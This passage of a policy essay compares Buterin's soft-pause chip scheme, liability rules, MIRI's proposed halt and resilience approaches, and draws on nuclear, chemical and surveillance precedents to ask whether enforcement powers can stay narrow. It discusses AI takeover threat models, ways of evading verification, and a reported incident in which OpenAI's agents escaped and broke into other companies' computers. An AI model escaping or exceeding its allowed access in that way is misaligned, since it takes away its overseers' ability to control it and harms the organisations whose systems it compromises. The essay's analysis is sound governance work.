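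In his imagined outbreak of 2042, filtered air has already slowed the virus. It dies out because 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket sensor detects it and stay at home if they test positive. If those people passed on nothing, the outbreak would shrink as long as each case would otherwise infect fewer than this many others:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

That is plausible for a moderately contagious disease. But each measles case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so filters would have to cut transmission of a similar germ by 79 to 86 per cent just to make it moderately contagious. Filters would help least among people who live together.

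In computing, he wants secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended. He also favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove one fact without revealing anything else. Someone could prove to a website that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are, so the site could block fake accounts without collecting names.

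Events in early December 2026 showed why defenders need to start early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI then explained in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that the US government published in August 2024. The defence had therefore existed for more than two years, but even these two companies plan to complete the switch only in the first half of 2027.

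This supports Buterin's case for building defences early but fits less well with his preference for openness, because the companies that warned defenders kept their models private and withheld their methods. Mowshowitz observes that such discoveries could be terrifying if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

Information is the hardest area to defend, because people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin favours Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X only if users from across the political spectrum approve it, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices indicate the odds. Both rely on many people's judgement, so no government office decides what is true. But a Community Notes correction usually appears after many people have read the post.

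### When attack is cheaper than defence

Buterin matches these defences to three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. MIRI objects that some attacks are far cheaper than any defence against them, and that the defence may come too late.

Defence can cost more than attack, as nuclear missiles illustrate. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, argued that the United States should deploy missile defences only if each addition cost less than the extra missiles an enemy would need to overcome it. No country has built a national defence that passes this test against a large arsenal, so the nuclear powers still rely mainly on the threat of retaliation. That threat might do little to deter an AI that has no cities to lose.

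Covid shows how a defense can come too late. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and Britain gave the first doses of a fully tested vaccine that December. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. A vaccine within a month would have saved many of them, but even that might not be fast enough if an attacker released several germs in many cities at once.

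Much also depends on whether one failure can spread. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding a cyberattack, the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, but a country can cope with losing one or two. A germ, by contrast, can spread from one undefended city to the others. An escaped superintelligence might be worse, since it could copy itself and search for weaknesses that nobody had noticed, so it might find routes beyond Buterin's three.

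His historical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. He argues that later technology often fixes the problems earlier technology caused, provided people make the effort. Smog and ozone damage fit this pattern because people survived while they worked on a solution. MIRI expects that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to fix it.

Buterin accepts much of this. He wrote in 2023 that his defences did not yet address superintelligence, and that people using hand-operated tools could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI. They would start with AI tools that respond closely to their users, then connect computers to their brains, and perhaps eventually run their minds on computers. This might take decades. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence may be only about six years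 away, which would leave too little time to build the defences.

### Would dispersed power stay dispersed?

Buterin doubts that competing developers would keep one another in check for long, and he notes that many ordinary markets have turned into monopolies. Ethereum's community tries to prevent any one program from running most of its network. It took deliberate, coordinated effort to cut the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70 per cent to below 45 per cent.

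In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained how faster-than-exponential growth could make a small lead widen. If two developers' AI improves at the same exponential rate, the one that is a year ahead keeps the same proportional advantage. If progress itself speeds up, the advantage grows. As a simple illustration, let a developer's ability equal 1 divided by the number of years it has left before runaway growth:

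| Leader's time left | Follower's time left | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 years | 1.25 times |
| 1 year | 2 years | 2 times |
| 0.1 years | 1.1 years | 11 times |

No real system would follow this formula to the end, but it shows how rivals could stay close to the leader for years and then suddenly lose the ability to check it.

In 2023 Buterin also ran nine small online polls on three platforms. He asked whether people would prefer a ten-year delay to advanced AI or a monopoly by a single company, government or international body with a ten-year head start. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one, though his followers are unlikely to be representative of the public. He also wondered whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, to a licensing system that left it to a few developers.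 Such a ban would be close to a halt, but he did not propose it.

### Liability before controls

By 2025 Buterin was considering what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He would start with liability, which lets people sue for harm an AI causes. He would put most of the liability on users, who decide what the AI does. They would then prefer tools that follow instructions over agents that act on their own. Many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that build or supply the AI liable.

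Buterin also suggests holding liable the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophe. If OpenAI's escaped agents had caused a disaster from the computers of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, his rule could have made those two companies pay part of the cost. Every company would then have a strong reason to secure its machines.

Buterin prefers liability to rules based on training cost, such as those in SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and within months DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. The limits in the MIRI agreement are set in FLOP instead of dollars, but better training methods would weaken them in the same way. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster, and he admits that liability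 doesn't solve that problem.

Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to other people is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, because it would go bankrupt long before covering the full cost. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. That would make companies more careful about dangers that cause smaller accidents first.

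### How the soft pause would work

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. This "soft pause" would give people time to prepare at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work under wartime urgency could be worth a century of complacent work.

Manufacturers would build a secure component into new industrial AI chips, but not into consumer devices. Each chip would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, all sent it digital signatures once a week. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, though anyone can check it. Any one of the bodies could start a pause by refusing to sign.

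The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not keep one customer's chips running while stopping another's. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls, so the bodies could not pass them secretly to an army. An official issuing the monthly licences Bourgon described could withhold them from an opposition party, but under Buterin's scheme the official would have to switch off the government's chips too.

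Because the soft pause aims for at most 99 per cent of compute, governments would not have to put switches in laptops or force every small country to take part. He also hopes that having to go online each week would be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumers. Developers would hardly notice the scheme until a crisis came.

The design makes accidental pauses more likely, though. If each body had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week, through a technical fault or a dispute, the chance of at least one unplanned worldwide shutdown in a year would be:

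1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14 per cent

A signer could also threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something else. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce both problems, but it would let two bodies overrule a third that saw danger.

Governments would also have to start years in advance, because existing chips do not have the component. If the stock of industrial chips doubled every year and every new chip had the component, the older chips would still make up 10 per cent of the total after 3.3 years and 1 per cent after 6.6. A state with its own factories could make chips without the component, and owners might tamper with theirs. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would need some of the access that the MIRI agreement requires.

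During a pause, ordinary users could lose more than they would under the MIRI agreement, which lets companies keep running existing models. Refusing the signatures would stop the chips that run chatbots, medical tools and scientific software as well as those that train new models. The soft pause would be easier on researchers because it does not ban ideas, but that also limits how long it could work. If methods kept improving threefold each year, they would make up for a 90 per cent cut in compute after 2.1 years and a 99 per cent cut after 4.2. If they improved tenfold each year, they would do so after one year and two years. Having less compute for experiments would probably slow this progress.

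Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause temporary. He expects that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. Five years may be too short. If the supercomputer has 100,000 H100s and the laptop has a tenth to a third of the computing power of one, the laptop's effective computing power would have to rise 12- to 16-fold each year. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the laptop would take nine or ten years to catch up. Either way, the delay would help only if people used it to build something more lasting.

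### A pause button, a building ban and "plan C"

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres. Buterin replied that it would be better to build the kind of "pause button" he had already described, for use if the risks became acute (Stocktwits, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, 2025). He also worried about harm to smaller, decentralised data centres (Asianet Newsable, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*).

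Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the idea into a bill in March 2026. It would pause new American data centres until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). A building ban would limit the growth of compute immediately, while a pause button would let people stop most compute later. But every chip that companies install without Buterin's secure component makes his plan harder to carry out. Congress could combine the two policies by allowing new data centres only if their chips included that component.

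Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) deals with a different substitute for a halt. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", means that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and warn the public. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it and wanted to keep open what he called plan C, in which AI companies that care about safety would race as far ahead as possible, pause together at the dangerous point, work on safety, and release their AI just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

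Buterin thinks plan C is effectively the same as open nationalism, because in both cases a group accelerates in the belief that it is the good side. His test for a plan is how it would work if everyone adopted it. Several laboratories following plan C would each see the others as a threat and race harder. He applies the same test to the proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should win a decisive lead and then force limits on China. If limits are necessary, Buterin would rather apply them to everybody equally.

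Buterin's alternative combines public access to models with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Public access could undermine the soft pause, because people can run a published model on consumer hardware that the signatures do not control. Public access gives defenders better tools today but makes a dangerous model harder to contain later. People would also need to decide which models were too dangerous to publish before they knew what the models could do.

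### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want to spread defences through society, but they are much less worried about superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They think research could reduce this uncertainty, much as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 after astronomers put the chance at 2 per cent in early 2025. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they treat deceptive AI as an engineering problem.

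The escape of OpenAI's agents is evidence for both sides. The company paused its training in response, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents had already broken into other companies, so testing a system before deployment does not keep everyone safe if the system can escape from the test.

To build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, and better security for hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures would help however AI develops. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course.

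They reject non-proliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations have powerful AI. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread, enforcement would have to become harsher as training gets cheaper, and a single leak could defeat the policy. If most users relied on a few models, one flaw could also affect them all, as when computer worms exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

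Only part of this applies to a halt. Licensing leaves a few companies with the most powerful AI, but a halt would stop those companies too, so there would be no new frontier model to steal. The objection about enforcement applies in full, and MIRI makes the same point when it argues for banning research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. A worldwide halt would clearly have the first two. It need not have the third if legislatures approved it, though the technical body's power to redefine banned research would come close to bypassing democratic procedures.

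They also warn that such powers would keep growing. Other digital technologies will follow AI, and each could become a reason for new controls, whereas nuclear inspectors did not have to rebuild their system every few years. They cite the old American restrictions on encryption, a technology that now protects online banking. Their warning is a good reason to define a halt's limits in advance, but it is less help in judging whether superintelligence is dangerous enough to need one, since encryption could never have escaped its users' control.

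Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run, but note that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary legislation, funding and coordination that resilience needs. This strengthens MIRI's worry about delay, because defences protect nobody until they are put in place.

### Where the positions meet

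| | Buterin | Narayanan and Kapoor | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | superintelligence, and permanent rule by a few | people and companies that misuse AI | superintelligence that nobody can control |
| Action now | build defences, spread access, make new chips pausable | strengthen institutions and defences | limit chips, training and research |
| If danger were near | liability, then a pause of one or two years | change course | a halt of possibly decades |
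| Main weakness | defences may not be ready when the pause ends | a dangerous model may already be public | secret projects, and abuse by the enforcers |

All three positions are compatible with better computer security, stronger protection against germs, and safeguards for whistleblowers, which would help with or without a halt. These measures could largely replace a halt if the main danger came from criminals, terrorists or careless companies using AI that people could still control, but not reliably if a superintelligence might escape. Buterin's willingness to cut off most of the world's compute suggests that he agrees. He differs from MIRI mainly on how long people could safely enforce a stop and what they should do in the meantime.

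Some recent proposals fall between the two. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, let independent auditors check, and move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year. Unlike the soft pause, this would give customers more compute, because companies would use more of their chips to serve them. But Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting system such as the MIRI agreement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) likewise argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably a deal with China.

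A government could use the same year to strengthen its defences and negotiate. The difficulty would come at the end of a soft pause, if the defences were still incomplete and nobody could show that superintelligence was safe. Under Buterin's plan, the three bodies would resume signing after a year or two. MIRI's reasoning implies that they should keep refusing, which would turn the soft pause into a halt.

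## Can enforcement powers be kept narrow and temporary?

If the operators of a soft pause kept refusing to sign, they would be using a power meant for a year or two to enforce a halt that might last decades. The danger depends on whether governments can limit such powers and then respect the limits. International inspectors have worked in nuclear plants since the 1960s and in chemical plants since 1997 without turning into a general police force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, American officials used a law about business records to collect the telephone records of many millions of people who were not suspected of anything.

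### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose cameras and seals help keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, had 1,388 facilities and other locations to check in 2024. The IAEA reports that its inspectors spent 14,777 days in the field that year, an average of about 40 people on site worldwide each day. It also had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras monitor places such as reactor halls and fuel ponds. They film technicians at work, but nobody uses them to learn what the technicians read or whom they meet at home. The agency can keep its monitoring this narrow because a nuclear bomb needs material that hardly anyone outside the industry has. An AI inspectorate could be as narrow only until consumer computers became powerful enough to build a dangerous model.

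Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked material that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, which inspectors visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Inspectors still struggle to show that a country is hiding nothing. In 2024, 137 countries had both full inspections and the protocol. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. In another 61, it could conclude only that the declared material was.

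The search for hidden nuclear sites has led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to collect more kinds of information. It now compares countries' declarations with satellite images, trade data and published sources, and is using machine learning to gather and process information more efficiently, as it described in 2025. Yet after more than 60 years, it still looks only for nuclear activity. Inspectors enforcing an AI halt would face the same pressure to look in more places.

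The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot force its way into a country, and North Korea admits no inspectors. In June 2022 Iran switched off surveillance cameras after the agency's board demanded that Iran cooperate. The next month Iran's nuclear chief said that 27 of them would stay off until negotiators restored the 2015 nuclear deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Seals Cameras Installed At Nuclear Facilities By UN Watchdog* (2022). After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to those sites. Almost a year later the IAEA (2026) reported that it still could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

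This weakness is one reason few people fear that the agency will become tyrannical. But a halt could not allow such gaps, because a large hidden cluster could finish a banned training run within hours. Inspectors would need access that no government could suspend, which the nuclear agency has never had. The nuclear rules are also lighter for the strongest countries. In the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, inspectors check only selected facilities that those governments have volunteered. The system has lasted despite this exemption, but those five countries already had nuclear weapons when they accepted these inspections. In a halt, the two countries with vetoes would be the most likely to build the AI it forbids.

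### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches many more private businesses. At the end of 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could inspect 5,072 industrial sites in 80 countries, and it carried out 200 industrial inspections that year (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, but only 137 of the 4,441 plants in the lowest-risk group. At that rate, a plant in that group could expect a visit about once every 32 years. In Britain, officials deal with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies and universities that work with certain chemicals must report what they do, admit inspectors, and get a licence for the most toxic ones.

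Occasional visits could also work for small AI clusters. A cluster of 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach the MIRI agreement's limit, so an inspection every three months might be enough if reliable records showed what the cluster had done. Large data centres could exceed the limit within a few hours, so they would need constant monitoring.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, a site may cover equipment, put papers away and log off computers. When inspectors test a sample, they can set the instrument to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so they learn whether a banned substance is present without learning the company's recipe. The United States went further and refused to let samples leave the country for analysis. That protects American firms, but it also prevents foreign laboratories from settling a disputed result.

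An agency that collects secrets is a target for theft. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) counted 10 incidents in 2024 in which member governments mishandled confidential information, down from 25 the year before, and it still faces many cyberattacks, some aimed at particular staff. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers, whom it accused of trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. An AI inspectorate could be a more attractive target, because it would hold code worth far more than most chemical recipes.

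Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage and had already stopped cooperating, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. The MIRI agreement would pass everything its inspectors learned to the US and Chinese governments, so other countries would suspect espionage from the start.

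It is harder to judge how much these inspections prevent. Most of the problems inspectors found in 2024 concerned declarations. They recommended further information after 108 of the 200 visits, and only 11 visits raised issues needing further attention. But countries decide what to declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors were still trying to establish the full extent of its weapons programme when its government fell in December 2024.

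### American telephone records after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to collect telephone records in bulk without a court order. From May 2006 the programme relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that practically all call records were relevant to terrorism, because analysts could not find the few useful ones without the rest. A secret court accepted this and renewed its orders about every 90 days. Telephone companies handed over the numbers on both ends of each call, its time and its length, but not its content.

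The court did set limits. Analysts could search for a number only if they had reasonable suspicion linking it to terrorism, and in 2012 they did so for fewer than 300 numbers. But a search could also return the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, illustrated the effect by supposing that each number had 75 new contacts:

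75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875

Three hundred searches of that size could reach more than 120 million numbers if they did not overlap.

The NSA also broke the rules. In 2009 it admitted that it had been comparing incoming records with a watch list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical part of the privacy rules had never functioned effectively. The public learned of the programme's scale only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

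That year, a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks. In January 2014 the oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 2015. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month, and bulk collection ended that November. After that, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to particular suspects.

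Even the smaller programme collected more than 500 million records from 40 targets in 2017. In 2018 the NSA found that it had received data it had no right to, and it deleted everything it had collected under the new system. It stopped using the system soon afterwards.

American institutions did end bulk collection of phone records, but it took them 14 years, and the decisive step was a leak that the government treated as a crime. Chip registers would contain much less about private lives. The danger is that officials enforcing a halt could reuse the legal reasoning and call almost any computer "relevant" to a search for hidden AI projects, just as they had treated every phone call as relevant to terrorism.

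### Do emergency powers recede?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in each crisis and never shrinks all the way back. Some powers remain in law, and people get used to the government doing more. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt invoked it in 1933 to close every bank in the country.

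Higgs's claim is about where government ends up after a crisis, so it allows for large retreats from the peak. Federal spending fell from more than 40 per cent of GDP during the Second World War to about 12 per cent in 1948, compared with about 10 per cent in 1940. Rationing ended within two years of the war. The powers that survive longest are often those that cost little and bother few voters. President Carter declared a national emergency during the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, which provides a legal basis for sanctions. The power to monitor a few thousand AI specialists would probably also cost little and bother few voters, so it could last as well.

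Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency than at other times. This may be partly because countries already in trouble declare more emergencies. But in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. If so, stronger emergency powers may not make people safer.

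*Pandemic backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, examined 144 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic and found no sign that governments which violated democratic standards had fewer deaths. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. The government gave up that power in June, but declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine in 2022 and was still extending it years later. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed on time. But the expiry date had less effect than it seemed to, because ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law.

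People could see when a flood or a wave of infections was over, but during a halt they may be unable to tell when superintelligence has become safe to build. An emergency is most likely to become permanent when officials can't tell that it has ended.

### Technical limits on what inspectors can see

Singapore's government promised to use its contact-tracing system only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that police could use the data in criminal investigations, and they had already tried to do so in a murder case. Apple and Google had designed a different system, in which phones exchanged random codes and checked for exposure themselves. This left no central list of contacts for police to demand, but it also prevented health officials from studying how the virus was spreading through those contacts. Engineers could build similar protections into the monitoring of AI, with a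 similar loss of information.

One method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. When a program loads, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key from the factory. An inspector can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. This check, called attestation, can show that a data centre is running an approved chatbot without revealing anyone's conversations. It does not cover undeclared chips or what people do with the chatbot's answers.

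The H100 chip already has a secure computing environment, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that using it to enforce AI rules still needs research and development. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google sells secure computing services, but neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offered this protection directly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that most hardware still lacks full on-chip controls. A possible shortcut is to have a small secure component authorise work that ordinary chips then carry out.

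The owner of a chip may be the party trying to deceive the inspectors. Academic researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can steal the keys that sign these certificates, so inspectors would still need seals, cameras and visits. Buyers also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, which the company denied. Some security features are built into the hardware, so if their cryptography fails, owners have to replace the chips. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this a practical worry, although the companies did not name the affected algorithms.

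Zero-knowledge proofs, which Buterin favours for checking identity online, could reduce the need to trust chips. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version for nuclear disarmament. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors, which the owner had secretly preloaded so that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a real warhead should add 3,000 counts to one detector, for example, the owner starts it at 7,000. Every detector then ends near 10,000, which reveals nothing about the warhead's design, while a fake produces different totals. To prevent cheating, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead.

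Such a proof could show that an AI training run stayed below a limit or used only permitted methods, while keeping the code and data secret. The difficulty is the computation needed to produce it. In a 2024 experiment, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million adjustable numbers. DeepSeek-V3 has about 67,000 times as many, and its training took many steps. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second, so the developer would do most of the computing, not the inspector. Even if proofs were quick to produce, they would cover only the training that the developer chose to prove.

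Inspectors could instead monitor data centres from outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that record random samples of the data moving between machines. Inspectors could rerun these samples, as under the MIRI agreement, and would not need many. If an operator lied about 1 per cent of its work, the chance that 300 random checks would find at least one lie is:

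1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Taps on individual chips would be very difficult to install, because data moves between chips and their memory at terabytes per second. Taps between servers are more practical but can't capture what happens inside a single server. Inspectors would also have to check that no data was leaving by another route. To protect users' privacy, they would have to rerun the samples in a sealed facility that reported only whether the results matched.

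*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that low-tech methods will matter most if governments need verification soon. It recommends building AI data centres separately from ordinary data centres and military sites, so that inspectors could monitor AI closely without seeing much else. Separation is cheap for new buildings, but many existing data centres do several kinds of work.

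### Legal limits and what they cost

A narrow mandate is the main protection against mission creep. A treaty could forbid governments to use what inspectors learned for tax collection, immigration control or commercial advantage, and courts could throw out evidence used in breach of that rule. This would barely weaken the halt, since inspectors would only have to ignore offences unrelated to AI. Limiting where they may look would weaken it much more, as Iraq's secret programme showed. A fixed list of banned research would prevent officials from adding a topic to silence a critic, but it would similarly weaken the halt by preventing them from quickly adding a dangerous new training method.

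Warrants guard against unjustified searches only if the judge considers a particular place or person. Judges who heard only the government's side approved the telephone programme for years, allowing it to collect everyone's records. A halt could require specific evidence for searches outside declared data centres, as American law does for challenge inspections of chemical sites. But inspectors could not then search widely for unusual electricity use or network traffic, which may be how they would find a hidden cluster.

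Splitting authority makes it harder for one government to use the controls against its rivals. Suppose that each of several independent bodies approves 90 per cent of justified inspections and, by mistake or malice, 10 per cent of unjustified ones:

| Who must agree | Justified inspections approved | Unjustified inspections approved |
|---|---|---|
| one body | 90% | 10% |
| both of two | 81% | 1% |
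| two of three | 97% | 3% |
| all three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree works better on both counts than relying on one. The calculation fails if two of the bodies collude or one of them is the suspect, which is the problem with the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused country cannot block one alone. This rule could let a hostile government use inspections to harass its enemies, although no country has requested one so far.

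Expiry dates are meant to stop powers from outlasting the reason for them, but renewal easily becomes routine. Congress extended section 215 of the Patriot Act several times before letting it lapse in 2015. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that in terrorist emergencies each renewal should need a larger majority in the legislature, rising from just over half to 60, 70 and eventually 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. Rising majorities work for a crisis that should be over in months, but few policies could keep 80 per cent support through a halt of several decades.

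An expiry date would also change who could end a halt. The MIRI agreement has none, so the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place against the other's wishes. If the council had to renew them every five years, either country could end them by refusing. People who mainly fear tyranny should prefer the renewal requirement, and people who mainly fear extinction should prefer no expiry date. A compromise would put short expiry dates on the powers most open to abuse, such as interviews with researchers, while leaving the limits on large training runs in place. The risk is that interviews would stop just as a secret project was starting.

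Published audits make secret abuse harder. The American oversight board could assess the telephone programme in public only after Snowden had revealed it. The auditor Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, calls for registration of the most advanced models, incident reports on a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits that cover testing as well as released products. She describes a university whose chatbot opened students' personal records unnecessarily. Engineers fixed the fault but did not record it, because no rule required them to. An inspectorate would need a rule requiring it to record its own mistakes. Detailed reports could show cheats where inspectors had not looked, so auditors might have to delay publishing some findings. Auditors also need protection from the people they audit. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the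 American oversight board, which left it with too few members to issue official reports.

### A citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly as a check. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both states and AI companies. Landemore thinks rival developers are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and takes a hare only after losing faith in the others. If a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare 3, a hunter should stay as long as the chance that everyone else stays is above 30 per cent. If the hare is worth 9, the chance has to be above 90 per cent.

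Landemore concludes that slowing AI requires assurance among rivals, but not a single world power in control of AI development. Rivals need evidence that the others are keeping their promises, and a witness they all believe. Outside evaluators can't fill that role if AI companies hire them and set the standards they apply. This is a good answer to people who assume that coordination needs a global ruler, but it depends on how much a government expects to gain by racing ahead. A government that expected a lasting military advantage might need near-certainty that its rivals were complying, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

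A citizens' assembly could make it harder for officials to extend their own powers, since its members would return to ordinary life afterwards. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The record is weaker at the global level, where a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery reported to the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, but governments had no duty to act on its advice. Members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak, and no government would share its best intelligence on a secret AI project with 100 members of the public. An assembly with the power to lift restrictions could also end a halt too early if its members were frightened or misinformed.

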